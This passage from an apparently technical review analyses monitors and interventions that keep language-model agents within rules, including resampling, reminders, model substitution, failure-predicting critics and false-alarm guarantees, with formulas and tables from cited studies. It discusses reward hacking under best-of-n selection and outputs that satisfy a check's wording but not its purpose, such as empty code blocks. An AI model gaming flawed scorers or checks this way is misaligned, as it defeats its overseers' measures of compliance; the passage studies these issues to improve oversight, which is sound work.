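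How large n has to be depends on where the score goes wrong. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, order a prompt's possible outputs by score, from rank 0 for the lowest to rank 1 for the highest. If Q(u) is the average true quality at rank u, the expected quality of the winner is:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ describes how likely the winner is to have each rank. With five draws, the winner comes from the top fifth of the ranking 67% of the time but from the top hundredth only 5% of the time. With 64 draws, it comes from the top hundredth about half the time. An error that affects only the very highest scores therefore has almost no effect at n = 5 but can ruin the result at n = 64. More draws can lower quality only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises.

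The effect of increasing n depends on the kind of error in the score. Gui and colleagues first treat the score as true quality plus an unrelated random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, extreme errors are so rare that quality keeps improving with n. If large errors are more common, quality levels off, and if very large errors are common enough, the selected output ends up no better than a random draw. If the errors are instead largest for bad outputs, selection can do worse than a random draw. A compliance checker could plausibly have this fault, since an evasive or confusing answer may both break a rule and make the violation harder to detect.

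In practice the damage seems to be rare. Gui and colleagues tested 13 scoring models on five public tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. Answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two draws and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B reduced correctness from the second draw, and using them to choose among 32 programs lowered it by about 17 points compared with taking one at random. None of the six failures was on IFEval, the closest of the five tasks to rule-following. But IFEval tests simple instructions about the format and length of single outputs, so the result is weak evidence about rules on the order of actions.

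A company can use labelled examples to find the n at which quality peaks and stop there. In the six bad combinations, doing so recovered 9.2 points compared with always drawing 32. Soft best-of-n, which chooses at random but favours higher scores, recovered the same amount without a separate limit for each task. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from soft selection in robot control, where the score combined safety with progress on the task and no single setting was best for both. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes selecting more pessimistically without retraining the scoring model.

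With the five draws that Alamdari and colleagues used, reward hacking is probably a smaller danger than either situations in which the model almost always breaks the rules or violations that the checker can't detect.

### Missed violations, false alarms and the substitute's own errors

Model substitution leaves two kinds of violation. The monitor misses some, and the substitute commits some of its own whenever it takes over. If v is the original violation rate, D the share of violations that the monitor detects, F the share of compliant steps that cause a false alarm, and s the substitute's violation rate when it takes over, then:

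remaining rate = v × (1 − D) + (v × D + (1 − v) × F) × s

If a model breaks a rule on 20% of steps and a monitor detects 80% of those violations, the monitor misses violations on 4% of all steps. If it also flags 10% of compliant steps, it flags 24% of all steps, 16% correctly and 8% by mistake. A substitute model that handles the flagged steps and breaks a rule on 5% of them adds violations on 1.2% of all steps, so the overall violation rate falls from 20% to 5.2%.

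Using the substitute on every step would give a violation rate of 5.0%, slightly lower than using it selectively. The monitor in this example therefore doesn't improve compliance over the substitute alone. It is useful because the original model still handles 76% of the steps, which matters if the substitute is expensive or, like the rules-only substitute in the delivery experiment, bad at the task.

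Selective substitution lowers the violation rate only if the substitute's own violation rate, s, is smaller than the share of triggers that are correct. In the example that share is two thirds, so even a mediocre substitute helps. When violations are rare, most triggers are false alarms. With an original rate of 1% and the same monitor, only 7.5% of triggers are correct. The substitute with a 5% violation rate then reduces the overall rate from 1% to about 0.7%, but one with a 10% violation rate would raise it to about 1.3%.

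The value of s should be measured on steps that trigger the monitor, because these are probably harder than average. A substitute that violates 5% of the time overall but 15% on such steps would leave a violation rate of 7.6% in the first example.

The same formula applies to a reminder or a redraw, with s as the violation rate after the intervention. For best-of-five, the calculation should start from the two-thirds violation rate on triggered steps, not the 20% average. If all triggered steps were alike and the checker were perfect, all five draws would be violations on (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of those steps, and the remaining rate would be 7.2%. If the model always violates on two thirds of the triggered steps and never on the others, resampling leaves the rate at 20%.

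### The break-even rule

An intervention can also spoil a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare runs of the same tasks with and without intervention. They call a run recovered if it fails without the intervention and succeeds with it, and disrupted if the reverse happens. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention recovers, and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts. The success rate then changes by:

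p × r − (1 − p) × d

An intervention that recovers a fraction r of failing runs and disrupts a fraction d of successful ones raises the success rate only if the failure rate p is greater than the break-even rate, p* = d / (r + d). If r is 20% and d is 10%, p* is one third. An agent that fails 50% of the time then gains 5 percentage points, but one that fails 20% of the time loses 4.

The substitution formula is a special case in which a violation counts as failure. A step recovers when the monitor detects the violation and the substitute complies, so r = D × (1 − s), or 76% in the example. A false alarm disrupts a step when the substitute violates the rule, so d = F × s, or 0.5%. The break-even violation rate is then about 0.65%, and substitution increases violations for agents whose rate is already lower.

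A company has to calculate p* for the task as well as for the rule, because a false alarm that leads to a compliant but useless action increases d only for the task. It can account for both effects in one calculation by counting only safe completions as successes.

### Testing the rule on three agents

Vasudev and colleagues measured task failure, not rule violations. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from the steps so far whether an agent would fail. On new tasks, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a failing case a higher risk than a successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. Each agent had at most 15 actions and 3 interventions per task.

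Three models served as agents on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, 30 GAIA tasks, which involve web searches and other tools, and 202 ALFWorld tasks in a simulated household. The researchers also ran each intervention with calibrated risks, which correct the critic's overconfidence. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over two or three runs:

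| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Undo | Undo, calibrated | Warning | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA: Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA: GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA: MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA: Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA: GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
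| GAIA: MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld: Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld: GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld: MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

No intervention improved results on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25 points or more on both. On ALFWorld, where agents nearly always failed, the largest gain was 2.8 points. That gain was statistically significant (p = 0.014) but smaller than the 4 points the test could reliably detect.

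Much of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the agent completed 51% of tasks when the calibrated critic decided which actions to undo, at the comparison's standard threshold, and 49% when actions were undone at random equally often. At all thresholds from 40% to 90%, the agent did worse than it did without intervention. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than one with 0.6 billion.

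The disrupted agents had typically found the right answer within their first two steps. One agent, asked which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" is in "Scream 2", had the correct answer at once. The critic intervened and the agent began to search, which triggered another intervention. The agent then ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer on 3.3% of HotPotQA tasks without interventions and on 46.1% with them. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps. On ALFWorld, however, delaying intervention removed the gain for Qwen-3-8B, and undoing only late actions reduced its success rate to 4.3%.

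More informative warnings did not reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation suited to the situation, success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B but fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1. Neither message named a rule or the required next action, which a constraint reminder can do. These results are a reason for caution about interruptions in general, but they don't settle whether reminders of specific rules work.

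The break-even rule needs no experimental support because it is arithmetic. The values of r, d and p from one set of paired runs determine the change in success on those runs. Whether values from a small pilot predict the effect on other tasks has to be tested. In a 50-task pilot of Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even rate was therefore about 82%, and the rule correctly predicted a gain on the full set. But an agent that fails 89% of the time completes only five or six of 50 tasks, so the estimate of d is based on very few successes.

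The paper's other figures fit the break-even rule less well. Pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, it reports r = 25% and d = 15% for GLM-4.7, and r = 17% and d = 22% for Qwen-3-8B, which give break-even failure rates of about 37% and 56%. On GAIA the two agents failed 66% and 81% of the time, so the rule predicts gains, but both did worse with every intervention. The pooled counts for GLM-4.7 include 58 recoveries and only 13 disruptions, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate that rose on neither benchmark. A company should estimate r and d separately for each kind of task, and use many more than 50 runs if successes or failures are rare.

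### Selecting among finished runs

An alternative to interrupting an agent is to let it finish twice and keep the better run. Vasudev and colleagues calculated upper limits for both approaches on HotPotQA. One limit assumes a critic that intervenes, by undoing actions, only in runs that would otherwise fail. The other assumes a judge that always recognises the better of two finished runs:

| Agent | No intervention | Perfectly targeted intervention | Perfect choice between two runs |
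|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Selection has the higher limit for all three agents, by 2 to 7 points, because it cannot disrupt a good run and gives each task a fresh attempt. The gains are still far below what the independence formula predicts. If every question were equally hard for Qwen-3-8B, both runs would fail 0.43², or 18%, of the time, but they actually did so 32% of the time.

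A real judge achieves much less. The researchers tried the critic as a judge on the few tasks where one run had succeeded and the other had failed. It chose correctly on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM-4.7 but on only 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B, fewer than the 4 expected by chance. These samples are too small to show how good selection could become, but the upper limits are clearly not a forecast of what a real judge would achieve.

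Choosing among finished runs also requires that the rejected runs have no lasting effects. This is possible when a model answers questions or writes code in a temporary copy of a project. When an agent issues refunds or sends emails, discarding a run does not undo those actions, so selection has to happen before each action takes effect, unless the company can simulate the whole task first.

### What a guarantee on false alarms covers

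If false alarms cause the disruption, limiting them also limits d. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives such a limit for monitors of long agent runs. The method uses past runs to learn simple conditions, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool returned an error". At each step of a new run, the monitor increases its evidence if one of the conditions holds and reduces it otherwise, and it intervenes when the evidence reaches a fixed level.

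The guarantee applies to the next run as a whole. With high confidence, it limits both the probability that the monitor intervenes in a run that needed no help and the probability that it misses one that did. It assumes that past and future runs of each kind are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also assumes that the learned monitor would behave similarly if a few training runs were different. A new model version, a changed prompt or a different group of customers could break exchangeability.

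The guaranteed limit on false alarms also includes terms for sampling error and instability, which are added to the error setting that a user chooses. Chen and colleagues chose a setting of 1% for a monitor on a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B. They trained the monitor on 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems, and tested it on 120 others. It stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. Because of the added terms, this doesn't contradict the guarantee. With only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

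A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that intervening is worthwhile, because it leaves r unknown. In this experiment the intervention was to stop the run, so r was zero. Stopping saved 34% of the tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. It also raised the success rate from 18.3% to 21.6% among runs that continued, but the number of successful runs fell from 22 to 19. To increase that number, the company would have to repair failing runs instead of stopping them, and measure how often the repair works.

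The method is also too slow to prevent a single forbidden action. The test allowed no intervention before step 50. With the learned settings, the evidence would have taken 73 steps to reach the required level even if a condition had held at every step, and the delivery agent would have delivered package 1 long before then.

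## One experiment that compares all three with no intervention

Alamdari and colleagues tested the three interventions on language-model agents in three simulated environments. They ran the agents with no intervention, resampling, reminders and model substitution, using 40 independent runs for each method. TRAC's monitor looked three steps ahead, and resampling drew five candidates.

### The tasks, rules and models

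The strictest loading rule in the delivery task lets the agent use only the area nearest the truck's door. This area holds one package, so an agent that follows the rule needs five trips to deliver all five. If the truck starts beside the packages, this takes 24 actions, compared with 18 for an agent that fills three areas at once, so the agent has a reason to break the rule. The rules about order (package 2 before 1, 3 before 2, and 5 before 4) require no extra actions if the agent picks a suitable sequence of trips.

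The other nine delivery rules describe how the truck works. For example, an area must be free before the agent loads a package into it. Breaking such a rule is more like a planning mistake than a breach of company policy, but it still counts towards the violation rate. An intervention could lower the rate just by helping the agent keep track of what is in the truck.

In the cooking game, the agent has to find four or five ingredients, cut them, prepare a meal and eat it. Alamdari and colleagues list rules for this game only under their auditing tests, and presumably reused them for this experiment. The agent must examine each item immediately after taking it, drop nothing and stay in the kitchen. It may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps.

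A three-step prediction is too short for the knife rule. The violation happens on the fourth step after the agent takes the knife, so the monitor cannot predict it until the agent is already holding the knife. By then, the agent can comply only by finding something to cut.

In the science task, the agent must mix paints into a target colour under eight rules. Several of these, like the door rule, concern the next step. For example, the agent must look around after entering a room. Others restrict which rooms it may enter or forbid it to pick up, pour or dunk the yellow paint. The next-step rules suit the method well because the monitor can easily predict a violation and the reminder can specify a definite action.

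Alamdari and colleagues used seven models across the paper's experiments: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the intervention experiment, they chose models strong enough to follow the task but not so strong that they rarely broke a rule. This choice is sensible because an intervention cannot improve a model that already complies. However, all seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and a newer model that breaks fewer rules would probably benefit less.

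### Violation rates

Alamdari and colleagues chart the violation rates with 95% confidence intervals but give no table of values. They report that the interventions consistently lowered violation rates across the three environments, by amounts that varied with the model and the task. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention helped. They don't list the interventions that failed to help or report a significance test for the differences.

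The 2026 paper also makes a stronger claim than an earlier workshop version, *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, by Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith. The workshop abstract claims that their monitors "can reduce violation rates", while the 2026 abstract describes the reductions as significant.

The size of any reduction depends on how the violation rate is defined, and the paper's description of the experiment doesn't include a definition. If the rate is the share of steps that break a rule, an intervention can lower it without preventing any violations. For example, an agent that breaks a rule on 3 of 30 steps has a rate of 10%. If a substitute model commits the same three violations but adds 20 harmless, pointless steps to the run, the rate falls to 6%. Counting violations per run would avoid this problem.

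The confidence intervals cover only part of the uncertainty. Alamdari and colleagues generated the cooking scenarios at random, but they describe only one delivery task and one science task. Repeating a task 40 times shows how much the agent's behaviour varies on that task, but not whether the result would hold for a different set of packages or a different paint experiment. A company should therefore treat the intervals as too narrow for its own purposes.

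### Task rewards

Alamdari and colleagues measured task performance by cumulative reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The delivery agent earns reward for each package it delivers, and the agents in the other two environments earn it for progress towards finishing the task. The delivery reward doesn't depend on whether the agent follows the rules, so an agent that delivers package 1 too early earns as much as one that delivers it at the right time.

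The paper also gives the rewards only in a chart. In the main text, Alamdari and colleagues write that violations fell without significant degradation in task performance. In the appendix, they claim only that the interventions "do not necessarily lead to significant degradation", which would still be true if some interventions lowered the reward for some models.

An experiment of this size could also miss a real drop in reward. For example, if the rewards of individual runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 and an intervention lowered the average reward from 0.8 to 0.7, a comparison of 40 runs with 40 runs would miss the drop about two times in three.

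Separate averages for violations and rewards also don't show how often an agent finishes the task without breaking a rule. If half of the runs earn full reward and half are free of violations, the share that meet both conditions could be anything from 0% to 50%. The safe-completion measure in *NOMOS* counts only runs that complete the task without a violation.

The reward result is most surprising for model substitution, because the substitute had no instructions to perform the task. Perhaps the original model usually recovered after a single wasted step, or perhaps the monitor rarely triggered, so the substitute had few chances to lower the reward. Alamdari and colleagues don't report the number of triggers, which would help to separate these explanations. Without it, readers can't work out how many of the triggers were false alarms or how often the substitute itself broke a rule.

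### Why "at least one helped" is a weak claim

If every intervention had lowered violations for every model and task, a company could choose any of them and expect some benefit. The finding that at least one helped in each case gives no such assurance. In this table of invented violation rates, every task benefits from one intervention, yet no intervention is better than the baseline on average:

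| Task | No intervention | Resampling | Reminder | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Cooking | 20% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Science | 20% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The real results are unlikely to be this extreme, since Alamdari and colleagues describe the reductions as consistent. But a company that picked one intervention in advance could still have picked one that left violations unchanged, or increased them, for its model and task.

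At least one of three interventions can also easily look good by chance. If none of them had any effect, the four average violation rates would differ only by luck. The baseline would have the lowest rate a quarter of the time, so at least one intervention would appear to help the other three quarters of the time. The probability of this happening in all twelve combinations of model and task would be about 3%, so the result is reasonable evidence that the interventions do something as a group, but much weaker evidence about any one of them in a particular case.

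Choosing the intervention that did best in the experiment exaggerates its benefit. Suppose that 20% of runs contain a violation whichever intervention the company uses. With 40 runs for each intervention, the lowest of the three violation rates would average about 15%, an apparent improvement of 5 percentage points due to chance. A company that selects an intervention this way should test it again on new runs before relying on the figure.

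### What differs between each intervention and the baseline

Resampling changed two things at once, because it also raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8, which can affect violations without any selection. This table extends the earlier example of an agent that either delivers package 1 too early or drives back for package 2. The last column assumes a perfect checker:

| Chance of early delivery at temperature 1 | One draw at 0.2 (baseline) | One draw at 0.8 | Best of five at 0.8 |
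|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 62% | 9% |
| 40% | 12% | 38% | 0.8% |

The higher temperature alone prevents almost a third of the early deliveries by the agent in the first row, but it triples those by the agent in the second row, where selection has to offset the increase. Resampling does better than the baseline in both cases, but comparing it only with the baseline can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of temperature.

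Because the baseline agent already had all the rules, the reminder could help through its emphasis, timing or wording. The instruction to double-check could also have led the model to reason for longer before answering. The experiment tests these possible effects together. A company whose rules appear only once, at the start of a long conversation, might see a larger effect.

Alamdari and colleagues describe the substitute as "a separate model specifically optimized for compliance", but in the experiment they used the original model with the rules-only prompt. This tests the effect of removing the model's task. If the delivery agent overfills the truck because this saves trips, removing the task removes that reason.

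The substitution results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of switching to a different model. A different model could keep the task instructions, but it might share the original model's weaknesses or introduce new ones.

### Comparisons that are missing

All three interventions relied on the same monitor, so the experiment can't separate the monitor's effect from that of the actions it triggered. Choosing when to intervene might matter a great deal, or random interruptions might have worked about as well as targeted ones, as they did in one of Vasudev and colleagues' tests.

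The monitor also called the model several extra times per step, and no condition gave the baseline agent the same amount of computation to use in another way. It could have spent this on reasoning for longer before each action. A fuller experiment would include at least these conditions:

| Possible explanation for fewer violations | Condition that would test it |
|---|---|
| The higher temperature, without any selection | One draw at 0.8 and no checker |
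| More emphasis on the rules, whatever the timing | The reminder at every step, with no trigger |
| Interrupting the agent at any point | Each intervention at random steps, as often as the monitor triggers it |
| The missing goal in the substitute's prompt | The same prompt with the task instructions added |
| More computation | An unmonitored agent that spends as much on reasoning |

The reminder at every step is probably the most useful of these for a company to try first. If it works as well as the triggered reminder, the company doesn't need a monitor.

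### Which labels the monitor used

The code that scored the finished runs used perfect labels, but Alamdari and colleagues don't specify whether the monitor also used them when it predicted violations. Their algorithm accepts any labeller, and elsewhere in the paper they use both code and language models as labellers.

Perfect labels would have been harder to get for predictions than for scoring, because the monitor judges continuations that the model has imagined, and the simulated world has no true state for those steps. Code can still label some imagined actions correctly from their wording, such as "deliver package 1". But "go to the kitchen" doesn't show whether the agent would get there, since the door might be closed. The researchers would have had to run each imagined action in a copy of the simulator to find out, and they don't mention doing so.

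If the monitor had better labels than a real product could provide, the results overstate what a company should expect. The paper's tests of language models as labellers give an idea of the difference. This table shows the share of labels that each model got right, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Labeller | Delivery | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% (±1) | 87% (±0.6) | 98% (±0.2) |
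| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% (±0.5) | 98% (±0.7) | 98% (±0.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% (±1) | 98% (±0.7) | 99% (±0.1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% (±0.5) | 98% (±0.7) | 98% (±0.2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% (±0.5) | 99% (±0.7) | 98% (±0.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% (±0.5) | 99% (±0.3) | 99% (±0.2) |

Alamdari and colleagues describe language models as highly effective labellers based on these figures. That is fair for the science task, and for the cooking game with every model except the smallest, but about one label in five was wrong in the delivery task. If errors are independent, a model that labels with 98% accuracy has about a 94% chance of getting three labels in a row right, compared with 47% at 78% accuracy.

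The delivery scores hardly differ between a small model and much larger ones, which suggests that paying for a better labeller would not help. Perhaps the prompt or the statements were unclear, or the labellers lacked information about the state of the truck. A company with this problem could try rewriting the statements or labelling with code.

These accuracies come from the auditing tests, which used a delivery task with 20 packages and a science task about measuring temperature. Labelling might be easier with five packages. Overall accuracy may also hide the errors that matter most. If most statements are false at most steps, a labeller can score well while missing the rare true ones, such as the statement that the agent is delivering package 1.

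Noisy labels were still useful for auditing. When Alamdari and colleagues checked finished logs, TRAC with labels from a small model detected violations better than the largest language models did by judging the logs directly. But auditing covers only what the agent has already done, whereas the monitor in the intervention experiment also has to predict what the agent will do.

### Related experiments

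Nobody appears to have published a replication of the intervention experiment by October 2026. Two studies of similar warnings found conflicting results, but neither uses that experiment's tasks or compares all three interventions.

*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested warnings in conversations where a model develops an idea from a written brief over several turns. After each of the first five turns, a small monitoring model checked every hard constraint. If it found a clear violation, it added a warning to the next turn, naming the constraint. The test covered 38 briefs with each of four models, which averaged 2.2 to 3.6 warnings per run. For three of the four, including Llama 3.3 70B, the warnings made no detectable difference to how often the model broke constraints it could still recall.

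When the monitor named a constraint in one warning, it named the same constraint in the next 65% of the time, compared with 50% for constraints it had not just named. Constraints that are hard to satisfy will come up repeatedly, so this doesn't mean that the warnings backfired. But the models evidently needed more than a reminder of the rule. These warnings also came after a violation, when the model had to repair an existing idea, whereas TRAC's reminder comes before the action.

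*AgentLTL* (2026) reports better results for warnings in a system that also blocks the forbidden action. Its agents use software tools under temporal-logic rules and receive a warning when they attempt a call that would break one. They repeated the call on their next turn after 0.16% of warnings about choosing the wrong branch of a procedure, 4.08% of warnings about a call's arguments, and less than 1.1% of warnings about the order or number of calls.

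These figures measure how agents respond to a blocked call combined with a warning, so they can't be compared directly with a violation rate. An agent that abandons one forbidden call may then attempt a different one or leave the task unfinished.

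## Experiments on resampling alone

In the experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, the agent drew five candidates only when a monitor predicted a violation, and it drew them at a higher temperature. Their result therefore can't isolate the effect of drawing five candidates. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested five draws on single written answers, using code to check them and no monitor.

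### Five draws under many constraints

Each prompt in Vasileva's benchmark asks for a short text on a given topic and sets between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. A prompt might ask for exactly three paragraphs, limit every word to eight letters and require the word "solar". A program removes contradictory combinations before the test, and code checks whether the text meets each constraint.

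Across 15 models, answers to prompts with eight constraints satisfied each constraint 41% of the time, but satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. The violation rate was therefore 59% per constraint and 94% per answer. The resampling test uses the stricter measure. Three models each wrote five answers to a prompt, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one answer satisfied every constraint. The table shows the gains over a single answer, in percentage points:

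| Model | Largest observed gain | Gain predicted for independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 22 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 | 51 |

If a single answer succeeds with probability p on every prompt, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The gain is largest when p is 33%, at about 53.5 points. The gains predicted in the table are close to this maximum, and the models achieved less than half of it.

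One would expect this shortfall if the model almost always fails on some prompts. For example, a model that never succeeds on 44% of prompts and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest would succeed on 34% of prompts with one draw and 55% with five, a gain of about 22 points. Ten draws would reach only 56%. The result rules out the simple formula as a forecast, but it doesn't prove that further draws are useless, because other mixtures of easy and hard prompts could produce the same gain and leave more room for improvement.

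Repeated text does not explain the repeated failures, since on average 4.98 or 4.99 of the five answers were distinct. A company that sees five different wordings from its model could easily conclude that the answers vary enough for resampling to help, when all five contain the same mistake.

Refusals may explain some of the repetition. GPT-5.2 refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that it failed, and a model that refuses a task as impossible will probably do so again. However, Llama models refused less than 1% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick gained hardly more from five draws than GPT-5.2 did.

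### Why the test assumes a perfect checker

Counting a prompt as a success if any of five answers succeeds assumes that the system can always identify a successful answer. A system that chose among the five at random would succeed only as often as one that drew a single answer. The assumption is reasonable for Vasileva's constraints, since a company could run the same code in its product. For a rule such as "greet the customer warmly", 22 points would be an upper limit, and the real gain would depend on how well a language model detects warmth.

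The code that checks answers can also make mistakes. In an earlier version of the benchmark with 30 constraint types, an audit found that 10.2% of reported failures had been handled incorrectly, often because a model had added a note about the rule that itself broke the rule. Vasileva fixed most of these problems, but one remained in the code that reads ordered lists, where about 27% of the sampled failures were correct answers in an unexpected format. If a model uses such a format every time, the checker will reject all five answers, and the model will appear to have failed repeatedly.

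The checking code also accepted answers that followed the wording of a rule but not its purpose. One constraint asks for a certain number of code blocks, and 82.4% of the answers that passed it included empty blocks. More draws would give such answers more chances to be selected. To avoid this, the company has to write a stricter check, such as one that requires code in each block.

### Different baselines within the same study

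The baselines in the intervention tests do not always match the main results. Vasileva gives each model a threshold, which is the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of its answers satisfy them all. GPT-5.5's threshold is seven in the main results but appears to be eight in the control condition of a test of planning.

A model that plans before answering needs more tokens, so Vasileva gave the control the same higher output limit as the planning condition, but no planning instruction. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the higher limit alone raised the threshold from three constraints to five. Without this control in the main results, planning would have looked very effective.

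The best-of-five test uses ordinary single answers as its baseline. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the single-answer threshold seems to be three in both this test and the main results, and resampling raised it to five. But the main results used temperature 0, and drawing five distinct answers requires a higher temperature. If Vasileva reused the single answers from the main results, the gain includes any effect of the temperature change.

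### Planning and self-correction

With output length held equal, planning made almost no difference. Vasileva tested it on Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and fitted a curve to the share of constraints satisfied when a prompt contains k of them:

- without planning: 93.0% × 0.948ᵏ⁻¹
- with planning: 90.2% × 0.952ᵏ⁻¹

At eight constraints, both curves are at about 64%. Two of the models wrote a plan every time and the third did so 56% of the time, so the models had not simply ignored the instruction to write one.

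Self-correction, in which each model received its own answer back with an instruction to check and revise it, helped more. The share of answers that satisfied every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus. A few of the second attempts failed for technical reasons, so the comparison is slightly uneven.

DeepSeek's gain may come mostly from having a second chance to mark its final answer properly, rather than from finding its own mistakes. In the main results, it left out the required answer tags about 27% of the time, partly because its reasoning used up the output limit. A company whose model often fails this way should first raise that limit. Doing so moved DeepSeek's threshold as much as five draws moved Claude 4.6 Opus's.

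These tests don't show whether self-correction is better than resampling, because the two methods were tested on different models. Resampling could not be tested on GPT-5.5 because callers can't set its temperature.

### Many draws with an exact score

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts in specific ways, such as "make this more formal and slightly shorter", without changing anything else. They gave each rewrite a graded score instead of a pass or fail. They used formulas to measure each text's reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length on scales from 0 to 1. The steering error is the distance between the requested values and those of the rewritten text.

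Models often changed properties that the request had not mentioned. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen values. Its median score for side effects was 0.718, where 0 means that all of the change was in the requested direction and 1 means that none of it was. An unrequested change can violate a company rule such as "shorten the text but keep its tone". However, the steering error measures how far the output departs from the request, not how often a model breaks such a rule.

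Adding explicit instructions, including one not to change anything else, did not solve the problem. Best-of-n reduced the error but needed many draws. Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler version of the task that measured only reading difficulty and formality, and the fine-tuned model rivalled the best of 128 draws. Fine-tuning requires more than black-box access, but the comparison shows that the original model could already write suitable texts but rarely did. If 1% of a model's outputs are suitable, five draws have only a 5% chance of including one, while 128 draws have a 72% chance.

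In this experiment, the system chose the text with the lowest steering error and the researchers scored it by the same measure, so an extra draw could only lower the error or leave it unchanged. Chang and colleagues used best-of-n partly to find out what the models were capable of. A company can expect the same benefit only if it can calculate exactly what it cares about.

### Selecting from a small test

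A system usually has to estimate which candidate will turn out best. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) studied such a case in optimisation software. A constraint model is a program that describes a problem, such as scheduling jobs on machines, in a form that a solver can use. (The constraints here are part of the problem, not rules for the language model's behaviour.) Rewriting the program can help the solver find better solutions in the same time.

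Voboril and Szeider mainly tested an agent that writes a new version, tests it and repairs any errors. For comparison, they also had a language model write several versions independently and chose among them with the same tests. In these tests, the solver ran each version on three small training problems, and a program checked that each solution satisfied every constraint in the original model. They then compared the chosen version with the original on ten new instances of each of 15 problems, with a limit of 60 seconds per instance.

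These results measure solution quality, not violations. The chosen version found a better solution than the original in 101 of the 150 cases with 5 candidates, 110 with 10 and 106 with 20. An oracle selector, which always picks the best candidate, would have done so in 128. The agent did about as well as sampling, with improvements in 68.5% of its 1,500 cases.

The small differences between 5, 10 and 20 candidates could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the original models' runs with different random seeds, about 3% of the verdicts in the agent experiment changed, which would be four or five cases out of 150. The gap between 110 and 128 is much larger, so better selection could have added more improvements than drawing 20 candidates instead of 5.

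The check for valid solutions seems to have worked well. In the 1,500 cases from the agent experiment, no chosen version returned a solution that broke the original constraints. The tests were worse at predicting quality, because a program that is fast on three small problems may be slow on others. A company selecting for both compliance and usefulness could similarly have an exact check for the rule but only a rough estimate of which compliant answer will help the customer.

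### Choosing each action of an agent

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on agents. At every step, one model proposed four or eight actions and a stronger model chose which one to carry out. The agents worked on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench v2.1, which involve writing programs, repairing software and processing data by typing commands into a computer.

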